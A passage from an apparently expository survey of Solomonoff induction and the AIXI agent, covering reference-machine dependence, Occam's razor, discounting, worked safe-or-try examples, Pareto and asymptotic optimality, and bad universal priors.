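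For the other direction, take any universal prior ξ and any average c over all the machines. Since ξ is a mixture of everything that a program can approximate from below, it contains c with some positive weight. Remove a small part δ of that weight and rescale the remainder to get another universal prior, ξ′. Then

ξ = (1 − δ) · ξ′ + δ · c,

which is itself an average over all the machines, with nearly all the weight on ξ′. Even the prior of the perverse machine V is such an average. Averaging therefore replaces the choice of a machine with the choice of a hyperprior, as Young acknowledges.

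His method does let the hyperprior learn from many separate sequences, by shifting weight towards machines that predicted the earlier ones well. Suppose the sequences are independent draws from one computable source, and the machine that generates them has a weight of 2^(−50). The method's total log loss then exceeds the source's by at most 50 bits, however many sequences there are. Experience can thus correct a poor hyperprior, but the amount of extra loss depends on the initial weights.

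### Does the prior justify Occam's razor?

Rathmanner and Hutter argue that the universal prior justifies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. If coin flips choose the machine's input bits, all inputs of the same length are equally likely, but short programs still get more weight. A preference for simplicity therefore seems to follow from having no preference among inputs.

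Sterkenburg replies that the fair coin is optional. The programs' bits could instead come from a coin that lands on 1 nine times out of ten. A program of twenty ones would then have a probability of 12 percent, and a program of twenty zeros a probability of 1 in 10^20, although both have the same length. Yet across all suitable universal machines, this coin yields the same class of priors as the fair one. The link between length and probability is therefore a feature of one way of describing these priors. The convergence proofs use only dominance, which does not depend on the description.

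The word "simple" also means little until someone chooses a language for the descriptions. Any probability distribution over strings has a code that gives a string of probability P a codeword of log₂(1/P) bits, rounded up. Favoring some strings over others in any such distribution therefore amounts to favoring short descriptions in some code.

A weak form of Occam's razor still holds on every machine. If a program can approximate a set of prior weights from below, then every hypothesis ν has a weight of at most C · 2^(−K(ν)), where C depends on the weights but not on ν. Such a prior can favour particular complex hypotheses, but not complex hypotheses in general. The theorem does not limit C, so it does not determine which of two given hypotheses should start with more weight.

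### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of Solomonoff induction often cite convergence when critics call it arbitrary, and computable approximations when critics object that it is incomputable. Sterkenburg reports that the philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that they cannot use both answers, because the approximations do not share this convergence.

An argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963 can be used to show that two computable approximations of Solomonoff induction may disagree forever if they use different reference machines. Given any computable predictor, one can construct a sequence by calculating its prediction in each round and appending a bit to which it gave a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. A second approximation, based on a machine with a short program for that sequence, can learn it quickly.

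Suppose k is 1,000 for the machine V, and someone approximates V's prior by running only programs shorter than 1,000 bits. None of these programs reaches U, so the approximation predicts with q. If q is a fair coin, the approximation gives a probability of 1/2 that the next bit is zero, however many zeros came before. Since q could be any computable predictor, every real prediction method approximates the universal prior on some machine. Sterkenburg thinks this makes the advice to approximate the prior nearly empty.

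Despite the dilemma, a defender can claim both computability and convergence for a limited list of computable hypotheses. If one of those hypotheses generates the data, any two computable mixtures that give positive weight to every hypothesis on the list will converge with probability 1. However, the list cannot cover every computable source, and someone has to choose what goes on it.

### Program length relative to what one already knows

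Ebtekar and colleagues propose favouring whatever is easily accessible to the predictor, given the information it already has, instead of seeking an absolute measure of simplicity. Someone who knows where to find a copy of *Hamlet* can use the words "Text of Hamlet" in place of the whole play. In the earlier example with 19 points, it is easy to write a method that settles on f(x) = x after seeing only f(4) = 4. A method that settled on the contrived rival that early would have to contain information equivalent to the later observations.

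Let q be an infinite string that holds the predictor's background information, such as its software and a snapshot of the web. The machine U can consult q while it runs a program, and M^q is the universal prior of U with access to q. A program can use a language or data set stored in q by including its address instead of its full contents.

Let μ_p be a rival predictor with code p. The information that p adds about the data x, for someone who already has q, is

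MI^q(p : x) = log₂( M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x) ),

where M^(p,q) can consult both strings. This is the number of bits by which access to p lowers the log loss on x. Theorem 3 of the paper is that, for all p, q and x,

loss of M^q − loss of μ_p ≤ MI^q(p : x) − MI^p(q : x) + constant ≤ MI^q(p : x) + constant,

where both losses are total log losses on x and the constants depend only on U.

The proof starts from the difference in losses, log₂(μ_p(x) / M^q(x)). A machine that can consult p can also run it, using coin flips for any randomness that p needs. M^p(x) is therefore at least a fixed fraction of μ_p(x), and the difference is at most log₂(M^p(x) / M^q(x)) plus a constant. This logarithm equals log₂(M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x)) − log₂(M^(p,q)(x) / M^p(x)) = MI^q(p : x) − MI^p(q : x). The subtracted term can be negative by at most a constant, because a program with access to q can ignore it. Dropping that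 term gives the simpler bound.

Suppose a rival's code contains a million random bits unrelated to the data. A bound based on the complexity of the code would allow this rival a million-bit advantage, but the new bound allows it almost none. If the code instead contains the next thousand coin flips to be predicted, the rival can have a thousand-bit advantage. A further theorem shows that nobody can reliably construct such a rival from q. If a program of r bits generates p from q and random flips, the expected value of MI^q(p : x) is at most r plus a constant.

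The result covers only log loss. If the loss is instead the number of wrong guesses, Putnam's construction yields a sequence on which every guess based on M^q is wrong. Either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time on this sequence, although both are too simple to contain information about it. Ebtekar and colleagues think such a sequence is unlikely to arise naturally, because constructing it requires the incomputable values of M^q.

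Whether the theorem answers the charge of arbitrariness depends on what the critic wants. Ebtekar and colleagues concede that a finite amount of background information can be built into the machine, which turns their method into ordinary Solomonoff induction on a different machine. Formally, they restate the old result, but they also give a reason for using one machine over another, which the old result lacked. A predictor's background information is not a matter of choice, and losing to a rival that nobody in its position could have written is little reason to fault it. They claim only that no realistic alternative will do much better than M^q, not that M^q will predict accurately.

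A critic could still propose V as the underlying machine. The theorem holds on V too, but programs on V must begin with k zeros to behave like programs on U, so the constant can grow with k. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend an underlying machine that keeps the constants small and that everyone can agree on, perhaps one that is easy to build from physical processes. Choosing it still requires a judgment about which machines are natural, but that judgment now affects only the constant.

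The advice to use all available information also does not specify how to use it. Suppose a predictor has already seen n zeros. If it treats them as the beginning of the data, the probability it assigns to the next bit being a 1 approaches zero as n grows. If it puts them in q and starts a new sequence, that probability stays above a fixed positive number for every n, because the predictor is now compared with other predictors on the new bits alone, including one that always starts with a 1. Restarting limits the excess loss on each new sequence separately, but the bound on the total grows with the number of sequences. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore prefer a single continuous sequence for minimizing total loss.

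## How AIXI chooses its actions

The loss bounds for Solomonoff induction assume that a forecaster's choices do not affect the data. Because an agent's actions affect what it observes, AIXI needs a separate prediction for each course of action it could take. It gets these predictions from a universal mixture of environments, denoted by the Greek letter ξ (xi). The name AIXI combines "AI" with "xi".

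### Environments as programs

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the agent and its environment as two Turing machines that share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts, each consisting of an observation and a reward, on the other for the agent to read. The machines take turns, and neither can read the other's working memory. The environment must write each percept before it reads the next action, so no percept can depend on a later action.

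A chess program is an environment in this sense. It reads the agent's move and prints its own, along with the reward.

The mixture ξ is the universal prior with a tape of actions added. If a_1…a_t are the actions so far and e_1…e_t the percepts, then

ξ(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the sum runs over the programs q that print e_1…e_t on the reference machine when they read a_1…a_t. The double bar separates the percepts, which the mixture predicts, from the actions, which it takes as given. As with M, one can also write ξ as a weighted sum of environments ν with weights w(ν), and the two versions agree up to a constant factor.

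As in Solomonoff induction, the mixture also covers random processes. For example, all the programs that contain the same slot machine's rules but list different outcomes together make up one random environment.

Bayes' rule updates the weights as it does in prediction, except that the probability of the percepts under each environment now depends on the actions. We write w(ν | history) for the updated, or posterior, weight of ν. Since rewards are part of the percepts, AIXI has to learn what earns reward the same way it learns everything else. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the mixture as a "world model" that covers both the environment and the reward function.

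The value of a policy π in the mixture is the average of its values in the separate environments, weighted by the posterior:

V_ξ(π) = Σ w(ν | history) · V_ν(π).

AIXI is the policy that maximizes this average after every history. The next section discusses whether that makes it a good policy in the true environment.

### Why actions are not evidence

AIXI uses Bayes' rule to update only on percepts. Applying M to the whole sequence of actions and percepts would also treat the agent's own actions as data. But although a person can infer from a stranger's umbrella that it may rain, they can't prevent rain by leaving their own umbrella at home.

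Suppose there are two hypotheses about the whole sequence. Under the first, the agent goes left and every reward is 1. Under the second, it goes right and every reward is 0. Neither hypothesis makes the rewards depend on the action. An agent that treated its action as evidence would still go left, because going left would rule out the second hypothesis. For AIXI, the hypotheses reduce to two environments, one that always gives reward 1 and one that always gives reward 0. Its action doesn't change their weights, so it is indifferent between left and right.

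Hutter wrote that he could rule out every alternative to his definition except one, which gives the actions their own universal distribution and then conditions on them. Treating actions as inputs assumes that they come from outside the environment, which is false for an agent that is part of the world it acts in (a later section discusses such agents).

### The formula, read from right to left

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version of AIXI in one line. It assumes a lifetime of m steps and no discounting. With o for observations and r for rewards, the action at step k is

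a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the last sum runs over every program q that prints o_1r_1…o_mr_m when it reads a_1…a_m.

The sum on the far right is ξ for one complete life. The first k − 1 actions and percepts have already happened, and the rest are one possible future. The sum includes only programs that reproduce the whole past and would also produce this future. The square bracket contains the total reward in that future.

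At step m, the last of the agent's life, the sum over o_m and r_m averages over what the environment might return after each possible final action, and max_{a_m} takes the highest of these averages. The same two operations then apply to step m − 1, and so on back to the present. The leftmost operation is "arg max", which returns the best action instead of its value. A true expected value would also require dividing by the probability of the past, but the formula can omit this because the divisor is the same for every action.

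Maximums and sums alternate in the formula because the agent and the environment take turns, with the agent choosing an action and the environment then supplying a percept. Each maximum is to the right of the sums over earlier percepts, so the agent's choice of action can depend on those percepts. Programs that play games of chance search the same kind of tree, called an expectimax tree.

With two actions and two percepts per step, the tree contains 4^100 possible futures after 100 steps, or about 10^60. Hutter considers a far larger problem, with roughly 65,000 bits of actions and percepts per step and a lifetime of about four billion steps. Such an agent almost never meets the same situation twice, so it cannot learn by counting what happened on earlier visits.

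### An example: safe or try

An agent has two actions. "Safe" gives a reward of 0.6 at every step. "Try" gives a reward of 1 at every step in environment A and 0 in environment B. The agent assigns a weight of 0.4 to A and 0.6 to B. It can learn which environment it is in by choosing Try once, but learns nothing about this from choosing Safe.

With one step left, Try is worth 0.4 and Safe 0.6. With two steps left, Try yields 1 at both steps in A, while in B it yields 0 once and the agent then switches to Safe. The expected total is 0.4 · 2 + 0.6 · 0.6 = 1.16, against 1.20 for Safe. With three steps left, the same calculation gives 0.4 · 3 + 0.6 · 1.2 = 1.92 for Try, against 1.80 for Safe. The table gives the value of each first action when the agent acts optimally afterwards.

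| Steps left | Safe | Try | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Safe |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.16 | Safe |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.92 | Try |
| 4 | 2.52 | 2.68 | Try |

The first attempt lowers expected reward by 0.2, from 0.6 to 0.4. It also gives a 40 percent chance of gaining an extra 0.4 in each later step, which adds 0.16 per step in expectation. It takes two later steps to make up for the loss, so the agent explores only when enough time remains to use what it learns. AIXI has no separate bonus for curiosity and values information only for the rewards it expects to gain by using it.

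The order of maximum and sum affects the result. If the agent had to fix all three actions in advance, it could not switch back to Safe after a failure, and its best plan would be to choose Safe every time, which earns 1.80. If it knew the environment before acting, it would earn 3 in A and 1.8 in B, an average of 2.28. The alternating formula gives 1.92, the value for an agent that does not know the environment but can react to what it observes.

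AIXI's own calculation would include many more environments. In some, Try gives a reward of 0 once and 1 from then on, so a single failure would lower AIXI's estimate of Try's value but wouldn't prove that Try always fails.

### Discounting and the horizon

The one-line formula needs a lifetime m, while the general version discounts the rewards and lets m go to infinity. Whether the agent explores depends on the discount function.

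Suppose that the agent in the example lives forever. If it tries now and not at the next step, it loses 0.2 now and gains 0.36 at the next step, where it earns 0.76 on average instead of 0.4. Trying now is therefore better than waiting one step if

0.36 · γ_{t+1} > 0.2 · γ_t,

which means that the next discount factor has to be more than 5/9 of the present one. Under geometric discounting, this ratio never changes. If it is above 5/9, the agent tries at once, and if it is below 5/9, the agent plays Safe forever. With γ_t = 1/t², the first three ratios are 1/4, 4/9 and 9/16, and the later ones are higher. This agent plays Safe twice and tries at the third step.

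The agent's horizon grows with its age. About 99 percent of the remaining discount weight lies within a period 99 times as long as the agent's life so far. Hutter finds this proportionality appealing and remarks that people seldom plan further ahead than they have already lived. But he prefers the discount 2^(−K(t)), whose effective horizon grows faster than any computable function. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* excludes this choice by requiring a computable discount function. It also shows that an agent can ignore steps beyond a cut-off with little error. If those steps carry 1 percent of the remaining discount weight, the estimate of a policy's value is wrong by at most 0.01.

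A short horizon can leave an agent with no basis for choosing between actions. In chess with a reward only for winning, an agent that looks one move ahead rates all moves equally until it can checkmate. Hutter shows that if the agent plays a series of independent games, extending the horizon past the end of the current game doesn't change the best move.

An unlimited horizon without discounting can be just as bad. Hutter imagines an agent that can take s² days of holiday after s consecutive days of work, with a reward of 1 for each day of holiday. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and then take 100 days of holiday. If the agent alternated two days of work with four of holiday, it would get only about 73 days of holiday. A longer lifetime makes it worth working longer first, so an agent with no last day keeps postponing its holiday and never gets any reward,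 even if it knows its environment perfectly.

A horizon that moves along with the agent causes a similar problem. Suppose an agent can take a prize only once, and taking it at step k gives a reward of k/(k+1). If the agent always counts the next ten rewards equally and ignores the rest, it plans at step 1 to take the prize at step 10. At step 2 it plans to take it at step 11, and it keeps delaying in this way forever. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) calls such behaviour time inconsistent and avoids it with a fixed lifetime. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) credits Strotz with showing that if discounting depends only on the delay until a reward arrives, it must be geometric to be time consistent. AIXI avoids the problem by tying each discount factor to a time step instead of a delay. The reward at step 100 has the weight γ_100 whether the agent is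 planning at step 1 or step 99, so reaching a situation gives the agent no reason to change what it planned to do there.

### Bounded rewards, finite choices and ties

The theory also bounds the rewards, usually between 0 and 1. Without a bound, the expected reward might be infinite or undefined. A 100-bit program has a weight of 2^(−100), but it can print a reward far larger than 2^100, and longer programs can print rewards that grow faster than their weights shrink. The exact range matters less, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them does not change which policy is best if environments never stop producing percepts.

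The sets of actions and percepts are finite. If an agent could name any positive whole number n and receive a reward of 1 − 1/n, a larger number would always earn more, so no best action would exist. An optimal policy is guaranteed to exist when rewards are bounded, the discount factors have a finite sum, and the sets of actions and percepts are finite.

When two actions have exactly the same value, AIXI may take either, and Hutter suggests choosing the alphabetically first so that the choice is definite. The choice doesn't change the expected reward under the mixture, but it can affect the reward earned in the true environment. If Safe gave a reward of 2/3 in the example, both actions would be worth exactly 2 with three steps left. But trying would earn 3 in A and 4/3 in B, while playing Safe would earn 2 in either. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015)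 construct a reference machine on which all policies tie for an agent with a given finite lifetime, so the tie-breaking rule determines everything the agent does.

### Is AIXI free of parameters?

Hutter presented AIXI in 2003 as a "parameter-free" theory. It does lack the settings that most learning algorithms require, such as a learning rate or an exploration rate. By contrast, the universal agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) has an exploration rate. It predicts its own future reward without planning and acts at random in a fixed share of steps.

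Several inputs remain open, though. Someone has to choose the reference machine, the discount function or lifetime, and the sets of actions and percepts. Someone also has to decide where the rewards come from. Hutter suggests that a robot's reward could combine the state of its battery and body with feedback from a teacher, but nothing in the formula favors this over any other signal. (A later section discusses agents with goals other than reward.)

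In 2003 Hutter called the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice and thought that AIXI depended only slightly on the machine. Leike and Hutter later concluded that AIXI is a relative theory, whose behavior depends on the machine. The example supports the later view. If the weight of A is 0.3 instead of 0.4, trying with three steps left is worth 0.3 · 3 + 0.7 · 1.2 = 1.74, less than the 1.80 from Safe. This change in the odds corresponds to less than one bit of program length. Data would soon correct a forecaster's slightly wrong prior, but this agent plays Safe for its whole life and never finds out whether it was in A.

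## In what sense AIXI is optimal

Hutter wrote in *Universal Artificial Intelligence* that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", and he proved several theorems in support. The theorems are correct, but they are weaker than the phrase suggests.

### The best policy under its own prior

By definition, AIXI has the highest expected reward of any policy under its universal mixture ξ. As *From AGI to ASI* notes, this does not make it the best policy in every environment. In the safe-or-try example, the agent with three steps left earns 1.2 in environment B, where always choosing Safe would earn 1.8.

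Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, restates the property as a limit on trade-offs, which he calls balanced Pareto optimality. When gains and losses are multiplied by each environment's prior weight, a rival policy's total gain over AIXI in some environments cannot exceed its total loss in the others. The weights can make this a loose limit. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's has 1/1024 of the weight, so a rival that loses 0.001 in the simpler environment could gain 1, the largest possible gain, in the more complex one.

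If someone's beliefs matched ξ, AIXI would be the best agent for them to build. But *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that designers often choose the prior as one component of the agent. It then makes little sense to judge the agent by that prior, so the paper uses the beliefs of the designer or a third party instead. The objection applies to AIXI because hardly anyone would claim that the prior defined by a particular reference machine matches their beliefs.

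### Pareto optimality

A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI has this property. AIXI maximizes average performance across the environments, weighted as in ξ. Every environment has a positive weight, so a policy that was sometimes better than AIXI and never worse would have a higher average, which is impossible.

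In a small class of environments, Pareto optimality rules out some policies. Suppose the class contains only A and B, and the agent has three steps. A policy that always chooses Try earns 3 in A and 0 in B. A policy that switches to Safe after a failure also earns 3 in A, but it earns 1.2 in B, so the first policy is not Pareto optimal.

We can add an environment C, in which the first reward is always 0. If the agent chooses Try at the second step, C gives a reward of 1 from then on. Otherwise it gives nothing. The stubborn policy earns 2 in C and the switching policy earns 0, so neither beats the other across all three environments. A policy that switches only after two failures still beats the stubborn one, because it does equally well in A and C and earns 0.6 in B. But we can add another environment that rewards a third Try after two failures.

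Leike and Hutter prove that for every policy π and every rival, the class of all computable environments contains one in which π does better. Suppose a rival does at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. Then there is some history h, consistent with both policies, after which they choose different actions. Define an environment that first returns the percepts in h, whatever the agent does. If the agent's next action is the one π would take, the environment gives a reward of 1 forever, and otherwise it gives 0 forever. Both policies earn the same rewards during h, but afterwards π earns the maximum and the rival earns nothing. The rival therefore does worse than π in this environment, which contradicts the assumption.

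The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only has to contain one finite history and one action. Every policy is therefore Pareto optimal, including one that repeats the same action whatever happens. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the proof to policies that randomize. Restricting the class of environments somewhat still leaves every policy Pareto optimal, because the environments used in the proof need only finitely many states.

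### Self-optimization

A policy is self-optimizing in a class of environments if its value approaches the best achievable value in each of them. Hutter proved that if some policy is self-optimizing in a class, then so is the policy that maximizes expected reward under a Bayesian mixture of that class.

The proof compares shortfalls, meaning the difference between the best achievable value in an environment and the value of the policy. The mixture's optimal policy has the smallest average shortfall, weighted by the current weights of the environments. If the shortfalls of some other policy all go to zero, the average shortfall of the mixture's optimal policy must go to zero as well. No shortfall is negative, so the true environment μ cannot contribute more than the whole average:

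shortfall in μ ≤ average shortfall / w(μ | history).

If the average shortfall is 0.001 and μ has a weight of 1 percent, the shortfall in μ is at most 0.1. With probability 1, the weight of μ does not shrink to zero, so the shortfall in μ shrinks to zero as the average does.

The theorem does not apply to AIXI, because no policy is self-optimizing in the class of all computable environments. For example, an agent might have to choose between two doors. In one environment, the left door leads to a reward of 1 forever and the right door to 0 forever, and in another environment the doors are swapped. The first action determines all later rewards, and an agent that does not know which environment it is in cannot be sure of choosing well.

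According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, the theorem has caused great confusion because Hutter's book does not make clear which histories the theorem refers to. Suppose the class consists of A and an environment H (for "hell"), which gives a reward of 0.6 for Safe but ends all reward once the agent chooses Try. A policy that chooses Try at the first step does as well as possible from then on in both environments, because it earns 1 per step in A and no action can earn anything in H. However, the theorem requires policies that do well in both environments from the agent's own history. If the agent has only ever chosen Safe, no such policies exist, because a policy has to choose Try to earn nearly 1 per step in A, and choosing Try ends all reward in H.

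### Learning the value of its own policy

AIXI learns to predict how well its own policy will do. With probability 1, the difference between its estimate of that policy's value and the true value goes to zero, a result known as on-policy value convergence. As in Solomonoff induction, this happens because the mixture ξ dominates the true environment μ, so its predictions converge to the true probabilities for the percepts that follow from the agent's own actions.

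This holds for every policy, even a bad one. An agent that always chooses Safe correctly expects 0.6 per step. But A, B and H all give 0.6 for Safe, so these rewards never change the relative weights of the three environments. If the agent is in A, its estimate for Try stays too low, and it never discovers that it could earn 1 per step.

### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary machine U to build the reference machine mentioned in the previous section, on which all policies tie. Their agent has a lifetime of m steps and, in the simplest case, two actions, 0 and 1. The new machine reads the first m bits of its program as a key and runs the rest on U. If the k-th bit of the key is 1, the machine swaps the agent's k-th action for the other one before the environment receives it. Otherwise, the action goes through unchanged.

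When coin flips supply the program, each bit of the key is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the environment receives a random action whatever the agent does. The agent cannot learn to correct for this, because each bit of the key affects only one step and carries no information about the others. Cryptographers use the same idea in the one-time pad, which hides a message by combining it with a random key of the same length.

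The mixture still includes every environment unscrambled, with a key of m zeros. But each of the other 2^m − 1 keys has the same weight as that one, and averaged over all the keys, every policy has the same expected reward. The machine stops scrambling after step m, so this equality no longer holds if the agent's lifetime exceeds m steps.

### The dogmatic prior

The dogmatic prior also works for agents that live forever. Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy π, such as "always do nothing", and a small number ε. They define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. The new mixture is

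ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ.

It is still universal, because it gives every environment in ξ a positive weight. The weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows. ν has 1/(1 + ε) of the total assigned weight, or about 99 percent if ε is 0.01.

The agent could find evidence against ν only by deviating from π. As long as it follows π, ν and ξ give every percept the same probability, so Bayes' rule changes their weights by the same factor, and ν still has 99 percent of the weight after a billion steps.

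The agent also has little to gain by deviating from π. If it deviates, it earns nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so the value of deviating is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The value of following π is the same under ν and ξ. As long as this value is above ε, the next action of π is therefore the only optimal one. With an ε of 0.01, the agent follows π as long as it expects to earn more than 1 percent of the maximum reward by doing so.

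Suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and π predicts only every third bit correctly. AIXI with this prior can keep earning a third of the maximum, although random guesses would earn half. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at this task if it looks only one step ahead, because once it is almost certain that π's next guess is wrong, it expects to lose almost no reward by deviating from π.

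For an agent with a finite lifetime, every deterministic policy is the only optimal one under some universal prior. (A later section discusses what this means for measures of intelligence.)

A much smaller weight can be enough to prevent exploration. In the safe-or-try example, give H a weight of h and divide the rest between A and B in the old ratio of 0.4 to 0.6. With three steps left, Try was worth 1.92 without H. Since trying earns nothing in H, it is now worth (1 − h) · 1.92, while Safe is still worth 1.80. Safe is better if

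h > 1 − 1.80/1.92 = 6.25 percent.

Above this threshold, the agent never chooses Try, because the rewards from Safe leave the weights unchanged and Try becomes less attractive as the remaining time shrinks. If the agent is in A, it earns 1.80 in total instead of 3. A four-bit program has a weight of 1/16, or 6.25 percent.

A longer life raises the threshold because the agent has more time to benefit from a successful attempt, but the threshold never exceeds 4/19, or about 21 percent. If H has more weight than that, the agent never tries, however long it lives.

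### Are these machines unnatural?

Leike and Hutter think both machines should count as unnatural. They give upper bounds on the number of extra bits that U needs to imitate each machine, and that each machine needs to imitate U. In the table, K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U on U itself.

| Prior | Bits for U to imitate the bad machine | Bits for the bad machine to imitate U |
|---|---|---|
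| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + constant | m |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + constant | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |

The case against the indifference machine is strong. None of its programs is shorter than m bits, and its designer must know the agent's lifetime in advance. For an agent that lives a billion steps, the machine uses a billion extra bits to imitate U.

A rule that admits only machines with short interpreters for one another would exclude the indifference machine but probably not the dogmatic one. With an ε of 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to imitate U. If π is as simple as "do nothing", U can also imitate the dogmatic machine with a fairly short interpreter.

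In prediction, 7 bits hardly matter because they add at most 7 bits to a forecaster's total log loss. But they can determine every action AIXI takes, which is why AIXI has no counterpart to the invariance theorem.

A better reason to call the dogmatic machine unnatural may be that it treats punishment and reward differently. On an ordinary machine, a program that rewards a given deviation is probably about as long as one that punishes it, so their effects would partly cancel out. Suppose that in the example, H and an environment in which Try always earns 1 each have a weight of 10 percent. With three steps left, Try is worth 0.8 · 1.92 + 0.1 · 3 = 1.836, and the agent chooses it. Without the rewarding environment, and with H still at 10 percent, Try would be worth only 1.728, and the agent would choose Safe.

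This defense is limited because the balance depends on program lengths, and a difference of a few bits can tip it. Leike and Hutter prove that bad machines exist, which leaves open how AIXI behaves on an ordinary one. But they also conclude that AIXI has no remaining optimality guarantee that is both nontrivial and independent of the machine.

### Where Bayesian agents learn to act well

The self-optimizing theorem is still useful for narrower classes of environments, and Hutter applies it to ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Hutter calls such a process ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often, so no mistake is permanent.

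To use the theorem, he needs one policy that is self-optimizing in this class. His policy acts at random for k steps, estimates how the environment responds to each action, and then acts optimally according to the estimate. The loss from errors in the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, while the random phase takes up a fraction k/m of a lifetime of m steps. If k is about m^(2/3), both losses are of the order of m^(−1/3). In a lifetime of a million steps, the agent would explore for about 10,000, or 1 percent. Since the losses go to zero as m grows, the theorem implies that the optimal policy for a mixture of such environments also approaches the best achievable average reward.

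With discounting, the agent's horizon has to grow without limit, so that exploration takes up a share of it that shrinks to zero. The discount 1/t² meets this condition but geometric discounting does not, which is why some agents with geometric discounting never try in the safe-or-try example, even though A and B are ergodic processes with a single state.

The guarantee applies only to an agent whose mixture is limited to ergodic processes. AIXI's mixture also contains H and every other computable trap, so a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI in any loop that yields some reward, even if the true environment is ergodic.

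Leike and Hutter trace these failures to a lack of exploration. Because AIXI discounts future rewards, it has to start collecting them early, while it still relies heavily on its prior. As a result, it explores too little to correct errors in the prior. Adding exploration can fix this, but it may also lead the agent into traps that AIXI would have avoided.

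## Exploration and agents that learn to act optimally

In the safe-or-try example, AIXI can keep choosing Safe forever even when Try gives more reward. Asymptotic optimality excludes such outcomes. It requires that, in every environment of a class, the gap between a policy's value and the best value achievable from the point it has reached shrinks to zero over time.

### Strong, in-mean and weak optimality

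*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration by John Aslanides, distinguishes three versions. In each, V* is the best achievable value in the true environment and V is the value of the policy.

- Strong: V* − V goes to zero with probability 1.
- In mean: the expected value of V* − V goes to zero.
- Weak: the average of V* − V over all steps so far goes to zero with probability 1.

The strong version implies the other two. To see how they differ, suppose an agent looks only one step ahead, so that its shortfall is 1 when it makes a mistake and 0 otherwise. If it makes mistakes at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, it is weakly optimal but not optimal in mean, because each of those mistakes is certain. If it instead makes a mistake at step t with probability 1/t, independently of earlier steps, it is optimal in mean but not strongly optimal, because the probabilities 1/t have an infinite sum, so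 the mistakes never end.

An agent can also be optimal in mean without being weakly optimal. One example is an agent whose life is divided into periods, each twice as long as the one before. With probability 1/k, it makes mistakes throughout the k-th period. The chance of a mistake at any given step shrinks to zero over time. But the agent makes mistakes throughout infinitely many periods, and by the end of each of them it has spent at least half its life making mistakes.

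### Why AIXI and other deterministic agents fail

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly optimal in all computable environments, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), the key idea of his proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. If an action has yielded no reward so far, the expected gain from testing it again can fall below the expected loss from the test and stay there. AIXI then misses any reward the action starts to yield later. Orseau's result covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior, so a better reference machine would not help. The dogmatic prior result is narrower in this respect, showing only that some reference machines are bad.

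Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all computable environments, provided the discount function is computable. Suppose the action "up" always gives a reward of 1/2, "down" gives 0, and the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. The best achievable value is 1/2. When the agent begins a run of three downs, its value is at most 0.9³ · 1/2, or about 0.36. A strongly optimal policy therefore makes no such runs after some step T.

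A second environment is the same except that, if the agent chooses down three times in a row after step T, down gives a reward of 1 from the third choice onwards. The policy never does this, so it receives the same percepts as before and still gets a reward of at most 1/2 per step. An agent that always chose down would have a value of 0.9² = 0.81. The second environment is computable because its program only has to contain the number T.

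A weakly optimal policy can exist, but no computable deterministic policy is weakly optimal, because an environment can compute such a policy's next action and give reward only for a different action.

Lattimore and Hutter show that no policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal under the discount 1/(k(k+1)), which makes the horizon grow in proportion to the agent's age. An environment might start giving high reward only after the agent has chosen the action "down" from some step t until step 2t. An agent that stops testing for this may miss the reward, but one that keeps testing at later and later ages spends half its life so far on each test, so its average shortfall does not converge to zero.

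### Bursts, optimism and random beliefs

For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that is weakly optimal in all deterministic computable environments. It goes through a list of these environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At step t, with probability 1/t, it also starts a burst of random actions that lasts log t steps. In its first million steps, it starts about 14 bursts and takes roughly a hundred random actions on average. The bursts have to get longer so that they eventually exceed the agent's horizon. If some sequence of actions within that horizon would expose an error in the agent's current model, each long burst has a fixed chance of containing that sequence, so one of the infinitely many bursts will eventually contain it.

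Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, replace random actions with optimism. In the deterministic case, their agent picks the environment with the highest achievable value among those that fit its history, and acts as if that environment were the true one. In the safe-or-try example, it assumes that it is in A and chooses Try. If a percept contradicts the assumption, the agent discards that environment and picks again from those that remain. If nothing ever contradicts it, the agent receives the value it expected, which is at least the highest achievable value in the true environment because the true environment was among the candidates.

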